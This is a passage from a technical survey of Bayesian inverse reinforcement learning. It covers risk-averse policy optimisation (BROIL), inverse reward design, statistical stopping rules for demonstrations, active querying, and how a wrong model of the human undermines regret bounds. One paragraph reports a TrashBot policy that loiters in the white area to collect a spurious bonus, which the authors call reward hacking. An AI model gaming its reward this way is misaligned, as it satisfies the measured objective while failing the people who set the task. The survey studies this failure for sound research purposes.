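Further tests use posteriors that Bayesian REX inferred from a few preferences. In TrashBot, a robot should collect rubbish in a white area and stay out of the grey border, and it learns this from three comparisons. In Reacher, a robot arm should reach a target without entering an uncertain region that none of the demonstrations enter. The table gives averages per episode:

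| Method | TrashBot: rubbish collected | TrashBot: steps in grey | Reacher: steps in target | Reacher: steps in uncertain region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying actions | 3.4 | 2.7 | 39.9 | 11.3 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

GAIL trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. RAIL, a version of GAIL, also guards against unlucky trajectories. Its poor results suggest that the main risk here comes from uncertainty about the reward rather than from chance events.

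In TrashBot, the preferred demonstrations also spent more time in the white area, so the most likely reward gives a small bonus for being there. Javed and colleagues suggest that the policy trained on this reward mostly stays in the white area to collect the bonus, a form of reward hacking. Many other rewards in the posterior penalise being in the white area, so under PG-BROIL the robot can't rely on the bonus and has to pick up rubbish. In the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 after three comparisons, and no other method scored above 1.7.

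For TrashBot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues report the results for the best λ, which was 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. An engineer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose λ this way, so performance in practice could be lower. The Reacher scores also vary widely between episodes, with standard deviations of 60 or more for time in the target under both PG-BROIL and the mean reward.

*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to a posterior over both transitions and rewards, which the agent updates as it acts, so the agent must be able to observe rewards. The method applies CVaR at each step of dynamic programming, whereas BROIL applies it once to the whole return. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds quantile gradients to CVaR optimisation, and *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*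 (2026) addresses human feedback that may be corrupted.

### A posterior from a hand-written reward

Both versions of BROIL can use a posterior from any source, including a reward that a designer wrote by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* treats such a proxy reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the environments where they tested it. If w̃ is the proxy and φ̃ are the feature counts the robot obtains by optimising it in the training environment, the probability that a designer with true weights w would write w̃ is

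P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃)

Suppose a designer writes r = 1 after testing the robot only on white floors. The count for red cells is then zero, so the likelihood is the same for every r, and the number 1 provides no information about the true penalty.

The constant that makes these probabilities sum to 1 is a sum over every proxy the designer might have written, and each term requires solving a planning problem. One approximation sums over a random sample of proxies instead. Another treats the proxy as β demonstrations with feature counts φ̃ and applies maximum-entropy IRL.

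The experiments use Lavaland, where a robot must reach a target quickly while staying off grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also contain 5% lava, which the designer forgot. A robot that follows the proxy literally may drive into the lava. The cautious robot usually goes around, because rewards that penalise lava are as consistent with the proxy as rewards that don't. In a second test, two sensors gave matching readings during training, but in new cells one indicates the target and the other indicates grass. The cautious robot heads for a target that both sensors indicate.

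In a harder version, the robot sees each cell as 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depends on the terrain, with no lava indicator. The cautious robot still avoided lava when the proxy was a linear function of these numbers. All methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

The planner maximises the return under the worst sampled reward. This is equivalent to BROIL with λ = 0 and α so close to 1 that the tail contains only one sample. Its caution therefore depends on how many rewards the analyst draws. With ten draws from the route posterior, there is a 20% chance that none has r above 2, and the robot then takes Short. With 50 draws, the chance is 0.03%.

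*Inverse Reward Design* tests two versions of this planner. One uses a single worst reward for the whole trajectory, and the other chooses the worst reward separately at each step. The second version can overstate the danger, but it avoided lava more reliably, probably because it only needs each dangerous kind of terrain to be penalised by at least one sample. The first version needs a single sample that penalises all of them.

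This planner avoids anything unfamiliar, including good things such as a giant pot of gold. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sampled weights, an aim that would also rule out the gold. *Inverse Reward Design* suggests asking the designer instead.

### Bounding the policy on fresh samples

Brown, Niekum and Petrik warn that BROIL does not guarantee safety and that its policies may not match people's intuitions about safe behaviour. BROIL protects only against the uncertainty in the posterior it uses. For example, policies that QVIRL optimised for the worst 10% of its own approximate posterior did hardly any better in the tail of the accurate posterior.

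Even with the right posterior, the CVaR that the program reports is not a safe bound, because the program computes it from the same samples it used to choose the policy. Suppose an analyst draws 20 rewards from the route posterior and optimises with λ = 0.9 and α = 0.95. The robot would take Long under the exact posterior, but it takes Short in about 35% of these 20-reward samples, none of which includes a reward with r = 20. Short's CVaR computed from those samples is −14 or better, although its true CVaR is −42.

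If the analyst had chosen Short before drawing the 20 rewards, the sample would lack r = 20 only 36% of the time. When the analyst uses the sample to choose the policy, every sample that leads to Short lacks r = 20.

The same problem affects Brown and Niekum's confidence bound. Its counting argument assumes that each sampled regret falls below the true VaR with probability α, which holds only if the analyst fixed the policy before drawing the rewards. The analyst can avoid the problem by optimising on one set of rewards and computing the bound on another, preferably from a separate Markov chain. The bound still requires at least 59 independent draws at α = 0.95, and Short's regret of 34 would appear in 95% of sets of 59 draws.

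Selection bias returns if the analyst bounds several policies on the fresh set and keeps the one that looks best. A simple correction is to divide δ by the number of policies. For ten candidates, such as ten values of λ, this raises the minimum number of draws from 59 to 104.

The risk of overfitting is greatest when a flexible policy is optimised against few samples. In the machine experiment, the worst 1% of 2,000 rewards is only 20 rewards, but the policy consists of just four probabilities. A neural network trained with PG-BROIL can overfit a sample of that size in far more ways.

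## Deciding when there are enough demonstrations

If the bound on a policy's regret is too high, the robot can ask for another demonstration, learn a new policy and compute the bound again, stopping once the bound is low enough. Computing the bound separately for each state also shows where another demonstration would be most useful.

### Stopping when the bound is low enough

Trinh and colleagues call a set of demonstrations D sufficient when

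P( regret(π, R*) ≤ ε | D ) ≥ α

Here π is the best policy for the most probable reward. The regret is normalised, so ε = 0.3 allows the robot to lose at most 30% of the difference between the best policy and a random one. In tasks with finitely many states, each demonstration is a single action in a single state. After each one, the robot samples rewards from the updated posterior, finds the new best policy and computes a 95% confidence bound on the VaR of that policy's normalised regret. It stops if the bound is at most ε, and otherwise asks for another demonstration.

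Trinh and colleagues compute the bound from the exact binomial distribution instead of the normal approximation. They use the k-th smallest regret, where k is the smallest number for which, with probability at least 0.95, at most k of the n draws fall below the true VaR. By their own derivation, this k is one too low, because the k-th smallest regret is a correct bound only if at most k − 1 draws fall below the VaR. With 1,000 draws and α = 0.95, they would use the 961st regret instead of the 962nd.

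The second version of the rule is for robots that already have a baseline policy. The robot uses the 1 − α quantile to compute a lower bound on its percentage improvement over that policy, and stops when this bound exceeds the required improvement.

### Four simulated tasks and eleven people

Trinh and colleagues tested the rule on a grid, a driving task, a simulated moon landing and Lavaworld, where a robot must reach a goal smoothly while avoiding lava. The simulated demonstrators gave optimal actions from random states in the first two tasks, and optimal trajectories from random starting points in the others. The comparison includes two simpler rules adapted from supervised learning:

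- Convergence: stop when the policy has not changed for p demonstrations in a row.
- Validation: set aside every i-th demonstration, and stop when the policy agrees with all of those set aside.

The F1 score measures how well each rule identifies the right moment to stop:

F1 = TP / ( TP + ½(FP + FN) )

TP is the number of cases where the robot stops and its true regret is at most ε, FP is the number where it stops while its true regret is still above ε, and FN is the number where it keeps asking for demonstrations although its true regret is already at most ε.

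With α = 0.95 and thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, the VaR rule had F1 scores close to 1.00 in the grid and driving tasks and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than validation. Convergence needed slightly fewer than the VaR rule, but its F1 scores were much lower. A policy can stop changing because the demonstrations repeat the same information. For example, if a person steps around a red cell ten times, the robot's policy may stay the same even though r could still be 6 or 20. In the two continuous tasks, the VaR rule needed fewer demonstrations than either alternative. Across the experiments, its F1 scores were significantly better than those of convergence but not those of validation.

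The rule based on improvement over a baseline scored between 0.95 and 1.00. It used about 67% of the states in the grid and driving tasks, and about six trajectories in the continuous ones. Its score fell slightly as the required improvement rose, because the conservative bound led the robot to keep requesting demonstrations when its policy was already good enough.

F1 weights both kinds of error equally, although their consequences are very different. With 95 correct stops and 10 errors, the score is 0.95 whether the robot asked ten unnecessary questions or started work with a bad policy ten times. For a dangerous task, the share of stops that come too early is more important than F1.

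In the user study, 11 people taught a robot in the grid and driving tasks without knowing which rule it was using. They then rated from 1 to 5 how well the final policy matched what they wanted. The threshold for the VaR rule was 0.3.

| Rule | Grid: states demonstrated | Grid: rating | Driving: states demonstrated | Driving: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR of regret | 22% | 4.31 | 25% | 4.15 |
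| Convergence | 45% | 3.47 | 69% | 3.00 |
| Validation | 64% | 4.00 | 60% | 4.00 |

The differences in the number of demonstrations are statistically significant, but the differences in ratings are not. Ratings are also an indirect test, since a person looking at a policy may overlook a serious mistake in a state the robot rarely visits.

People's demonstrations were sometimes suboptimal (14% in the grid and 8% in driving), yet the VaR rule needed over 60% fewer of them than in simulation. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people chose more informative states than random selection would. Bayesian IRL doesn't use the choice of states as evidence, because its likelihood covers only which action a person takes in a given state.

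### Does repeated checking weaken the guarantee?

A robot that checks its bound after every demonstration has many chances to stop by mistake. In a conventional statistical test, repeated checking raises the error rate unless the analyst corrects for it. Whether it does here depends on which of the two meanings of 95% applies to the guarantee.

Suppose the four probabilities in the route example are the prior, and a person with β = 0.5 repeatedly chooses between Short and Long. After each choice, the robot picks the best route for the most probable r. It stops if this route is right with a posterior probability of at least 95%. (Since the wrong route has a normalised regret of 2, this is Trinh and colleagues' rule for any ε below 2, with an exactly known posterior.) The possible outcomes within three choices are:

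| Person's choices | How often, averaged over the prior | Robot's decision | Probability that its route is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 71.6% | Stop, take Short | 0.7% |
| Long, Short | 11.7% | Stop, take Short | 3.9% |
| Long, Long, Long | 14.2% | Stop, take Long | 4.1% |
| Long, Long, Short | 2.5% | Keep asking | 17% |

Whenever the robot stops, the probability of error is below 5%, and it averages 1.6% over all stops. Repeated checking doesn't weaken the Bayesian guarantee, because the stopping condition holds for each set of demonstrations at which the robot stops and so must also hold on average over all such sets.

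But in households where r = 6, the person takes Short by mistake 4.7% of the time, and one such mistake in the first two choices is enough to make the robot stop with the wrong route. This happens in 9.3% of these households. If the robot checked only once, after three choices, it would take two mistakes to mislead it, and the error rate would be 0.7%. Repeated checking can greatly increase the risk for people with a particular reward, while the average over everyone stays within the stated limit.

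Statisticians call this problem optional stopping. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) states the Bayesian result that, among all experiments that end with posterior odds of 10 to 1, the first hypothesis is true ten times as often as the second, whatever the stopping rule. *Experimentation Platforms Meet Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which covers online experiments, adds the condition that the decision to stop may use only past and present data. A robot that stops when its bound is low enough meets this condition, but an engineer violates it by stopping the process because they privately know that the policy is good.

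The result also requires the prior and the model of the person to be correct. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) accepts the result for priors that express a real belief, but not for every kind of prior in common use. This matters because Trinh and colleagues use a uniform prior, which analysts often choose for convenience. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) cites work by Donald Rubin and Paul Rosenbaum showing that stopping rules based on the data make Bayesian conclusions more sensitive to a wrong model. The robot stops as soon as its posterior gives enough confidence, so a model that produces false confidence will also make it stop too early.

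The optional-stopping result doesn't cover the error from sampling the posterior. The robot draws new rewards after each demonstration, and each time there is up to a 5% chance that the bound falls below the true VaR. If the true VaR stayed just above ε for 20 checks, the chance of wrongly declaring the demonstrations sufficient at least once could be as high as 64%. Trinh and colleagues don't correct for this, but doing so would take little extra computation. Dividing the 5% by the 20 checks moves the bound from the 962nd smallest of 1,000 sampled regrets to about the 969th, and raises the minimum number of independent draws from 59 to 117.

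To get a guarantee that holds for every possible reward, the analyst needs a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with the stated probability. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove such a result for rewards that are linear in known features and for people whose choices are somewhat random, to a known degree. The stated confidence doesn't fall however often the analyst checks. But the sequence starts only after a warm-up period, and nobody can calculate its exact length because it depends on the true reward. Villin and colleagues can calculate a looser bound on the length that doesn't depend on the reward, but in their experiments they set the warm-up to a third of the demonstrations.

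### Asking about the riskiest state

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2018) introduces ActiveVaR, in which the robot decides what to demonstrate, instead of the person or chance as in the methods so far. The robot computes the VaR of the regret from each possible starting state and asks what to do in the state where the VaR is highest. It stops asking when the highest VaR is below ε. This is stricter than a bound on regret averaged over starting states, because a single risky state is enough to keep the robot asking.

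Earlier methods often selected the state where the person's action was hardest to predict. Brown and colleagues use a small grid of coloured cells to show how this can waste questions. After the same first question as ActiveVaR, an earlier method selects another cell beside a blue one, although a robot starting there has to cross blue whatever it does. ActiveVaR selects a cell beside a yellow one, where the person's answer could change the route.

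In 8 × 8 grids with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced regret faster than the older method or random questions. Its advantage over random questions depends on how rare the informative states are. In a grid where only a few features mattered, random questions took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst regret below 0.01. Trinh and colleagues combined ActiveVaR with their stopping rule and report a smaller saving over random selection, about 13% of states.

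The robot can also start in the riskiest state, show what it would do from there and have the person mark the good and bad parts. For this kind of question, Brown and colleagues compared ActiveVaR with ARC, which chooses the trajectory expected to give the most information about the reward. ARC learned more from each question but took 866 seconds to choose one, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR.

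In another test, a robot had to learn to set a table from demonstrations with randomly arranged objects, for example that a vase belongs in the centre or a spoon in a bowl. It made smaller errors when it asked about the riskiest of 50 possible arrangements than when it asked at random. The loss here is the distance between where the robot would put the object and where the person would, so the threshold can be set in centimetres. For tasks without a natural unit, Brown and colleagues suggest dividing the regret by the best possible return. Like percentage improvement over a baseline, this measure works only if the return it divides by is positive.

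### Asking where the policy is wrong

The regret from a state includes mistakes that the robot might make later, so ActiveVaR may ask about the wrong state. Bajgar and colleagues illustrate this with two states in a row. The two actions in the first state give rewards of +2 and −2, and those in the second give +10 and −10. The robot doesn't know which action is better in either state. With γ = 0.9, its regret could be as high as 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 from the first state and 20 from the second, so ActiveVaR asks about the first. If the robot is equally likely to start in either state, its expected regret is 10.5. Learning the right action in the first state lowers this only to 9.5, while learning it in the second lowers it to 1.

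Bajgar and colleagues therefore use the immediate regret, which is the loss from following the policy for one step and acting optimally afterwards:

immediate regret(s) = V*(s) − Q*(s, π(s))

In the example, this is at most 4 in the first state and at most 20 in the second. They also compute it against each alternative action a, as max{0, Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, π(s))}, and sort the result into three classes:

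- Correct: the immediate regret is zero.
- Approximately correct: it is above zero but below ε(1 − γ).
- Not correct: it is ε(1 − γ) or more.

The factor 1 − γ is there because a loss of ε(1 − γ) at every step adds up to a discounted total of ε.

The PAC-EIG method chooses the starting state from which a demonstration is expected to provide the most information about these classes. The robot samples Q* from the posterior, finds the classes for each sample, and simulates what a person with those action values would do. A starting state is useful if knowing the classes would considerably change the person's predicted behaviour. The person can demonstrate a single action or a whole trajectory, and a trajectory is often easier to provide. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that the policy's regret is below ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ.

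Seeking information about the total regret can fail, although it would be simpler. Suppose one action is worth 0 and two others are worth 50 and −100, but the robot doesn't know which of those two is better. If it maximises its expected return, it chooses the first action, and its regret is certain to be 50. No question can provide more information about this regret, even though learning which action is worth 50 would help the robot do better. Comparing the chosen action with each alternative separately avoids this problem, because the robot is still uncertain how each one compares.

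Bajgar and colleagues prove that PAC-EIG can't get stuck. As long as no policy meets the PAC condition, there is a state where asking for one action has an expected information gain of at least

δ (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))² / ( 4 |A|² (|A| − 1)³ |S| )

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The proof shows that in some state the robot's action has a real chance of being best and also a real chance of being clearly worse than some alternative. A person would behave differently in these two cases, so their answer is informative. Because the initial uncertainty about the classes is finite, the questions must eventually end. The expected number needed is at most

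4 ln 3 · |A|³ (|A| − 1)⁴ |S|² / ( δ (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))² )

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, known transition probabilities, a Boltzmann-rational person with a known β, and δ of at most ½. It also assumes that, while learning, the robot chooses the action most likely to be optimal in each state. The proof uses the exact posterior, which the experiments could only approximate with samples.

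In one test, on a 6 × 6 grid, the robot had to learn the penalties for mud, water and lava. One corner was a jail with no way out. An earlier method by Kweon, Hwang and Park (2023) chooses the starting state where the person's actions are hardest to predict. All actions in the jail are equivalent, so the person chooses among them at random. The method therefore started every demonstration in the jail, which gave no useful information. PAC-EIG found the best policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 versions of the test. So did Reward-EIG, a related method by Bajgar and colleagues that targets information about the reward itself.

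On 10 × 10 grids with only two starting cells, the best method was a version of PAC-EIG that weights each state by how often the policy visits it. By the 50th question, its true regret was zero and it met the PAC condition with ε = δ = 0.1. Plain PAC-EIG did no better there than ActiveVaR or Reward-EIG, so the improvement came from the weighting. On 8 × 8 grids where the robot could start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched the new methods, so it is still a strong choice despite the two-state example.

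For the settings of the 10 × 10 test, the formula gives an upper limit of about 9 trillion questions. Bajgar and colleagues don't claim that the limit is tight. In practice, it is useful as an assurance that learning continues until the policy meets the condition, but the decision to stop still has to be based on the posterior.

All these methods require a posterior with roughly the right spread. An overconfident posterior makes the robot ask less useful questions and may also make it stop too early. In the Reward-EIG tests in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, AVRIL stopped improving after about 10 questions, while QVIRL nearly matched the much slower MCMC. QVIRL also makes active questions practical in larger tasks. With QVIRL, both ActiveVaR and Reward-EIG did much better than random questions in the moon-landing task.

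### Changing the environment

Sometimes no question about the existing environment is informative enough. Choosing between one white and one red cell barely distinguishes r = 6 from r = 20. The robot's owner could instead lay out a fork with one red cell on one side and ten white cells on the other. With β = 0.5, a person with r = 6 would cross the red cell 88% of the time, and a person with r = 20 less than 1% of the time. The answer would matter if the robot will later work on other floors.

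Villin and colleagues' method chooses the next environment from a given set in this way. In a test with 100 mazes, the method without the warm-up that the proof requires needed 20 demonstrations to reach a worst-case regret that took 100 when the demonstrator went through the mazes in turn. With the warm-up, it caught up after about 60. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator then wandered at random, which revealed that all the cells within reach were equally good. In the jail, random behaviour was uninformative because the robot already knew every action there had the same result.

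### Theory for perfect demonstrators

Older bounds would be impractical as stopping rules. Guaranteeing a normalised regret of 0.5 in Trinh and colleagues' grids would take 64,963 demonstrations with Abbeel and Ng's bound and 146,166 with Syed and Schapire's. Guaranteeing a regret of 0.1 would take about 1.6 million and 3.7 million, respectively.

Another line of theory asks how much data any algorithm would need. Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive a minimum of order n log n for finding a reward that explains an optimal policy in a task with n states. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set the harder goal of recovering the whole set of rewards under which the expert is optimal. Every reward in the true set must be within ε of one in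 the estimated set, and vice versa. For tasks of H steps whose transition probabilities can change from step to step, the number of samples needed in the worst case is at least of order

H³ |S| |A| / ε² · ( log(1/δ) + |S| )

If the transition probabilities stay the same, H² replaces H³. For an 8 × 8 grid with five actions, 12 steps, rewards between −1 and 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.03, the exact formula then gives at least 131,000 samples.

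Metelli and colleagues also analyse a simple algorithm that comes close to this minimum. It samples every action in every state equally often and stops once its error limits are all below ε. The guarantee holds for every possible task when the algorithm stops, so repeated checking does not weaken it.

These figures are not comparable with the number of questions in PAC-EIG. In their main results, Metelli and colleagues assume the expert's policy is known and use samples to learn the transition probabilities, whereas in PAC-EIG the transitions are known and the person's answers are unreliable. With known transitions and a perfect expert, one answer per state is enough to find an optimal policy, which means 64 answers for the 8 × 8 grid. A Boltzmann-rational person might give the wrong answer in any state, so the robot may have to ask about the same state several times.

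In this theory too, the task is harder when the expert is imperfect. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) derives lower bounds for learning from an optimal expert together with several worse ones. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) considers a single expert whose shortfall lies within known limits. Recovering the set of compatible rewards can then require at least as many observations of the expert as there are states, even in tasks where the reward and transitions are linear in known features. This is infeasible in large environments. Bayesian methods can need far fewer observations because they don't try to recover the whole set. They can stop once the rewards that would make the policy bad are improbable enough, though how soon that happens depends on the prior.

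## Testing whether the bound survives a wrong model of the human

Every posterior bound so far depends on assumptions about the person: how reliable their choices are (β), how those choices follow from their reward, which features they care about, and which rewards were plausible to begin with. If one of these assumptions is wrong, a 95% bound can fail much more than 5% of the time. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because they all come from the wrong distribution.

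### Overestimating the person's reliability

Suppose the four probabilities in the route example are the prior, and the robot sees the person take Short once. What the robot learns from this trip depends on β:

| | Before the trip | After it, β = 0.5 | After it, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of r = 1 | 60% | 73.8% | 64.5% |
| Probability of r = 2 | 25% | 25.5% | 25.7% |
| Probability of r = 6 | 10% | 0.7% | 8.3% |
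| Probability of r = 20 | 5% | 3 in a billion | 1.5% |
| VaR of Short's regret, α = 0.99 | 34 | 0 | 34 |

A trip on Short almost rules out a high penalty for red if β = 0.5, as in the earlier sampling example, but it could easily be a mistake if β = 0.05. If r is 20 and the person's β is 0.05, they take Short on 15% of trips, so an analyst who assumes β = 0.5 has a 15% chance of reporting a bound of zero after the first trip.

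In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−β × loss), where the loss is how much worse the choice was than the best one. For Short at r = 20, the loss is 34, so the limit is 0.18 with β = 0.05 and 4 in 100 million with β = 0.5. In their simulations, a robot received five pieces of feedback and computed the exact posterior over 1,000 candidate rewards. When the simulated person was very noisy, assuming β = 1 led to much higher regret than using the true β. Setting β too low did less harm than setting it too high.

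Brown and Niekum tested their bound on the same kind of 9 × 9 grids as before, with a demonstrator that took the best action 80% of the time and a random one 20% of the time. With β = 50, the VaR bounds often fell below the true regret. Values of β above 1 and up to 10 gave highly accurate bounds that were still tighter than the feature-count bound. Earlier work had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrations, so a default from the literature could easily have been too high here.

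The size of the exponent explains the failure. If the random actions are spread evenly over the four directions, the demonstrator takes the best action 17 times as often as any particular wrong one, however much the wrong one lowers the return. For an action that lowers the return by 0.2, the Boltzmann formula gives a ratio of about 7 with β = 10 and 22,000 with β = 50. A few random steps are then enough to shift the posterior towards rewards under which those steps look sensible.

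Assuming a low β isn't always the cautious choice for a bound, although Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on that side. Suppose the person's β is 0.5 and they take Long. The probability of r = 20 then rises from 5% to 17.6%, and Short's VaR at α = 0.90 is 34. An analyst who assumes β = 0.05 would raise the probability only to 8.7% and report a VaR of 6. A low β keeps the posterior close to the prior, which is safe only if the prior is pessimistic enough. It is safer to compute the bound for several plausible values of β and report the highest bound.

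A single value may not suit all the evidence. The preferences that Brown and colleagues use in Bayesian REX can come from a person or be generated automatically from the order in which a learning agent produced the trajectories, and these two sources produce different errors.

### Mistakes that all point the same way

Boltzmann rationality treats mistakes as random, but people also make systematic ones. Suppose red cells are slippery. Each crossing has a 10% chance of a fall with a penalty of 200, so r = 20. The person wrongly believes the chance is 1% and acts as if r = 2. With β = 0.5, they take Short on 73% of trips.

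After ten trips, seven of them by Short, the robot's posterior probability that Short is the wrong route is only 1 in 20 million. At any usual risk level, the bound on its regret is zero, but the true regret is 34. Nothing in the data looks odd, because a careful person with r = 2 would behave exactly the same way.

*Human irrationality* (2021) measures how much such mistakes matter in random MDPs and a driving task. It compares a robot that uses the correct model of each irrationality with one that always assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 10. The harm from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between the irrationalities. In one gridworld example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. If the robot assumes the person considered both rewards, it concludes that the distant one can't be much better.

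The robot can also be wrong about which options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who couldn't properly assess the cheaper of two packages. A robot that doesn't realise this concludes that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst, under their true reward, of the options the robot thinks they had, so the robot updates strongly towards the opposite reward. On the robot's floor, this could happen if the person had never heard of Long, because they would take Short on every trip, even with r = 20.

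### A reason that isn't on the feature list

Now suppose the person judges falls correctly, so r = 20, but Long passes a glass cabinet that they are afraid of hitting. This lowers their return for Long by 40, and the robot has no feature for the cabinet. The person's returns are −42 for Short and −48 for Long, so with β = 0.5 they take Short 95% of the time.

The robot can explain this only by lowering r. After one trip by Short, its posterior is the same as in the β = 0.5 column above. Short is the better route while the cabinet is there, so the bound of zero is correct by luck. If someone moves the cabinet, Short's regret becomes 34, but the bound stays at zero. A missing feature therefore distorts the weights of the features the robot does have, and the damage may appear only when the environment changes. The spread of the sampled rewards doesn't reveal this distortion, for the same reason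 it didn't reveal the shared errors in the Atari tests.

### A prior that is slightly off

A wrong prior can make the bound wrong even if the model of the person is perfect. If the probability of r = 20 is 6% instead of 5%, with the extra percentage point taken from r = 1, Short's VaR at α = 0.95 rises from 6 to 34, while its mean regret rises only from 2.3 to 2.6.

Few analysts could justify a prior probability of 5% over one of 6%, and the demonstrations may not outweigh the difference. At the fork with one white and one red cell, with β = 1, the demonstrator must choose white about 27 times to raise the odds of r = 20 against r = 6 as much as that change in the prior does. An analyst can check how much the bound depends on the prior by moving a few per cent of it towards the worst rewards and recomputing.

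A prior that excludes the true value of r is worse, because no evidence can give that value a positive probability. If the analyst had listed only r = 1, 2 and 6, the bound on Short's regret could never exceed 6. If a person with r = 20 always took Long, the robot's posterior would converge to r = 6.

### Why more data can make the bound worse

If the model of the human is wrong, more data usually narrows the posterior without making it correct. After n independent choices, the log-odds between two candidate rewards are roughly n times the difference in their average log-likelihoods. The posterior therefore concentrates on whichever candidate best predicts how often the person makes each choice, even if that candidate is false.

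Suppose the analyst assumes β = 0.5 for the person in the earlier example, who has r = 20 and β = 0.05. A typical set of 13 trips contains two by Short. Under the analyst's model, two such mistakes are almost impossible if r = 20 but only unlikely if r = 6. The posterior probability of r = 6 becomes 99.9%, and the probability of r = 20 falls below one in a trillion. With the correct β, the same trips would raise the probability of r = 20 to 68%. Before the robot observed any trips, Short's VaR at α = 0.99 was 34, which was correct. After 13 trips it is 6, and more trips only make the analyst more certain of this figure.

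Guarantees about sample size don't cover errors from a wrong model of the human. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) derives bounds on the estimation error within its assumed model of choice. It notes that when behaviour comes from a different process, the recovered reward is still well defined but may not be the person's own.

Errors in a prior are often less harmful than errors in the choice rule. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) studies how to infer rewards by watching someone who is still learning which of several options is best. In a test with four options and 2,000 rounds, the observer assumed the wrong variance for the demonstrator's initial beliefs about one option. The errors were largest at the start and generally shrank as observations accumulated. When the observer assumed the wrong choice rule, an error remained. The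 test concerned the demonstrator's prior, not the analyst's prior over rewards, but the same reasoning applies to the analyst's prior if it gives the truth some probability and the person's choices are informative about the truth.

### Can behaviour reveal both values and biases?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone isn't enough to infer a person's biases along with their reward, which would be the obvious way to correct a wrong model of the person. They describe a person by a reward R and a "planner" p, a function that turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's skills and biases. The robot sees only the resulting policy π = p(R).

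For any policy π and any reward, some planner produces π from that reward, because a planner may ignore the reward and always output π. Unlike the usual ambiguity in IRL, this one can't necessarily be resolved by watching the person in more environments. In the slippery floor example, which is a mild case, a careful person with r = 2 and an overconfident one with r = 20 take Short equally often.

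One might hope that the simplest explanation would be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Several absurd explanations are then about as simple as an explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and follows π regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each action that π prescribes and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
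- The person hates doing what π prescribes and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A realistic account of human biases takes a much longer program. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also gives an account that is about as simple as the original and predicts the same behaviour, but in which the person wants the opposite. The argument relies on a "reasonable" programming language, because one could design a language in which the correct account is the shortest.

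If the robot knows nothing about the planner, its possible regret is large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues that every policy has, for some reward, at least half the largest regret any policy could have. The largest regret in the route example is 34, so the theorem would give a regret of at least 17, but the minimax-regret policy loses at most 3.58 in expectation. The theorem doesn't apply here because the example's limits on r exclude the opposite rewards, such as one for a person who enjoys red cells.

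Armstrong and Mindermann call that exclusion a normative assumption, which observation can't supply. For the bounds, this means at least part of the model of the person has to come from outside the demonstrations. People often agree on when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they share many such assumptions, so Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that inferring values is hopeless.

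### How large an error can a small bias cause?

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give both a pessimistic and an optimistic answer. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the actual and assumed probabilities of actions, which is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ more.

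The pessimistic result concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there could be a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes in every state, but for whom the most likely reward is badly wrong, with a squared error in its parameters of more than half the largest possible. The proof alters the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset. Single points on a continuous scale have almost no effect on the overall divergence, but the likelihood of the data depends entirely on those points. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist, because the person would have to favour one exact pedal position and avoid positions right beside it.

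The optimistic result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Seen as a function of the reward parameters θ, the log-probability of every action has to curve downwards at a rate of at least κ (c in their notation). Then

E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/κ) · E[ KL(actual behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour) ]

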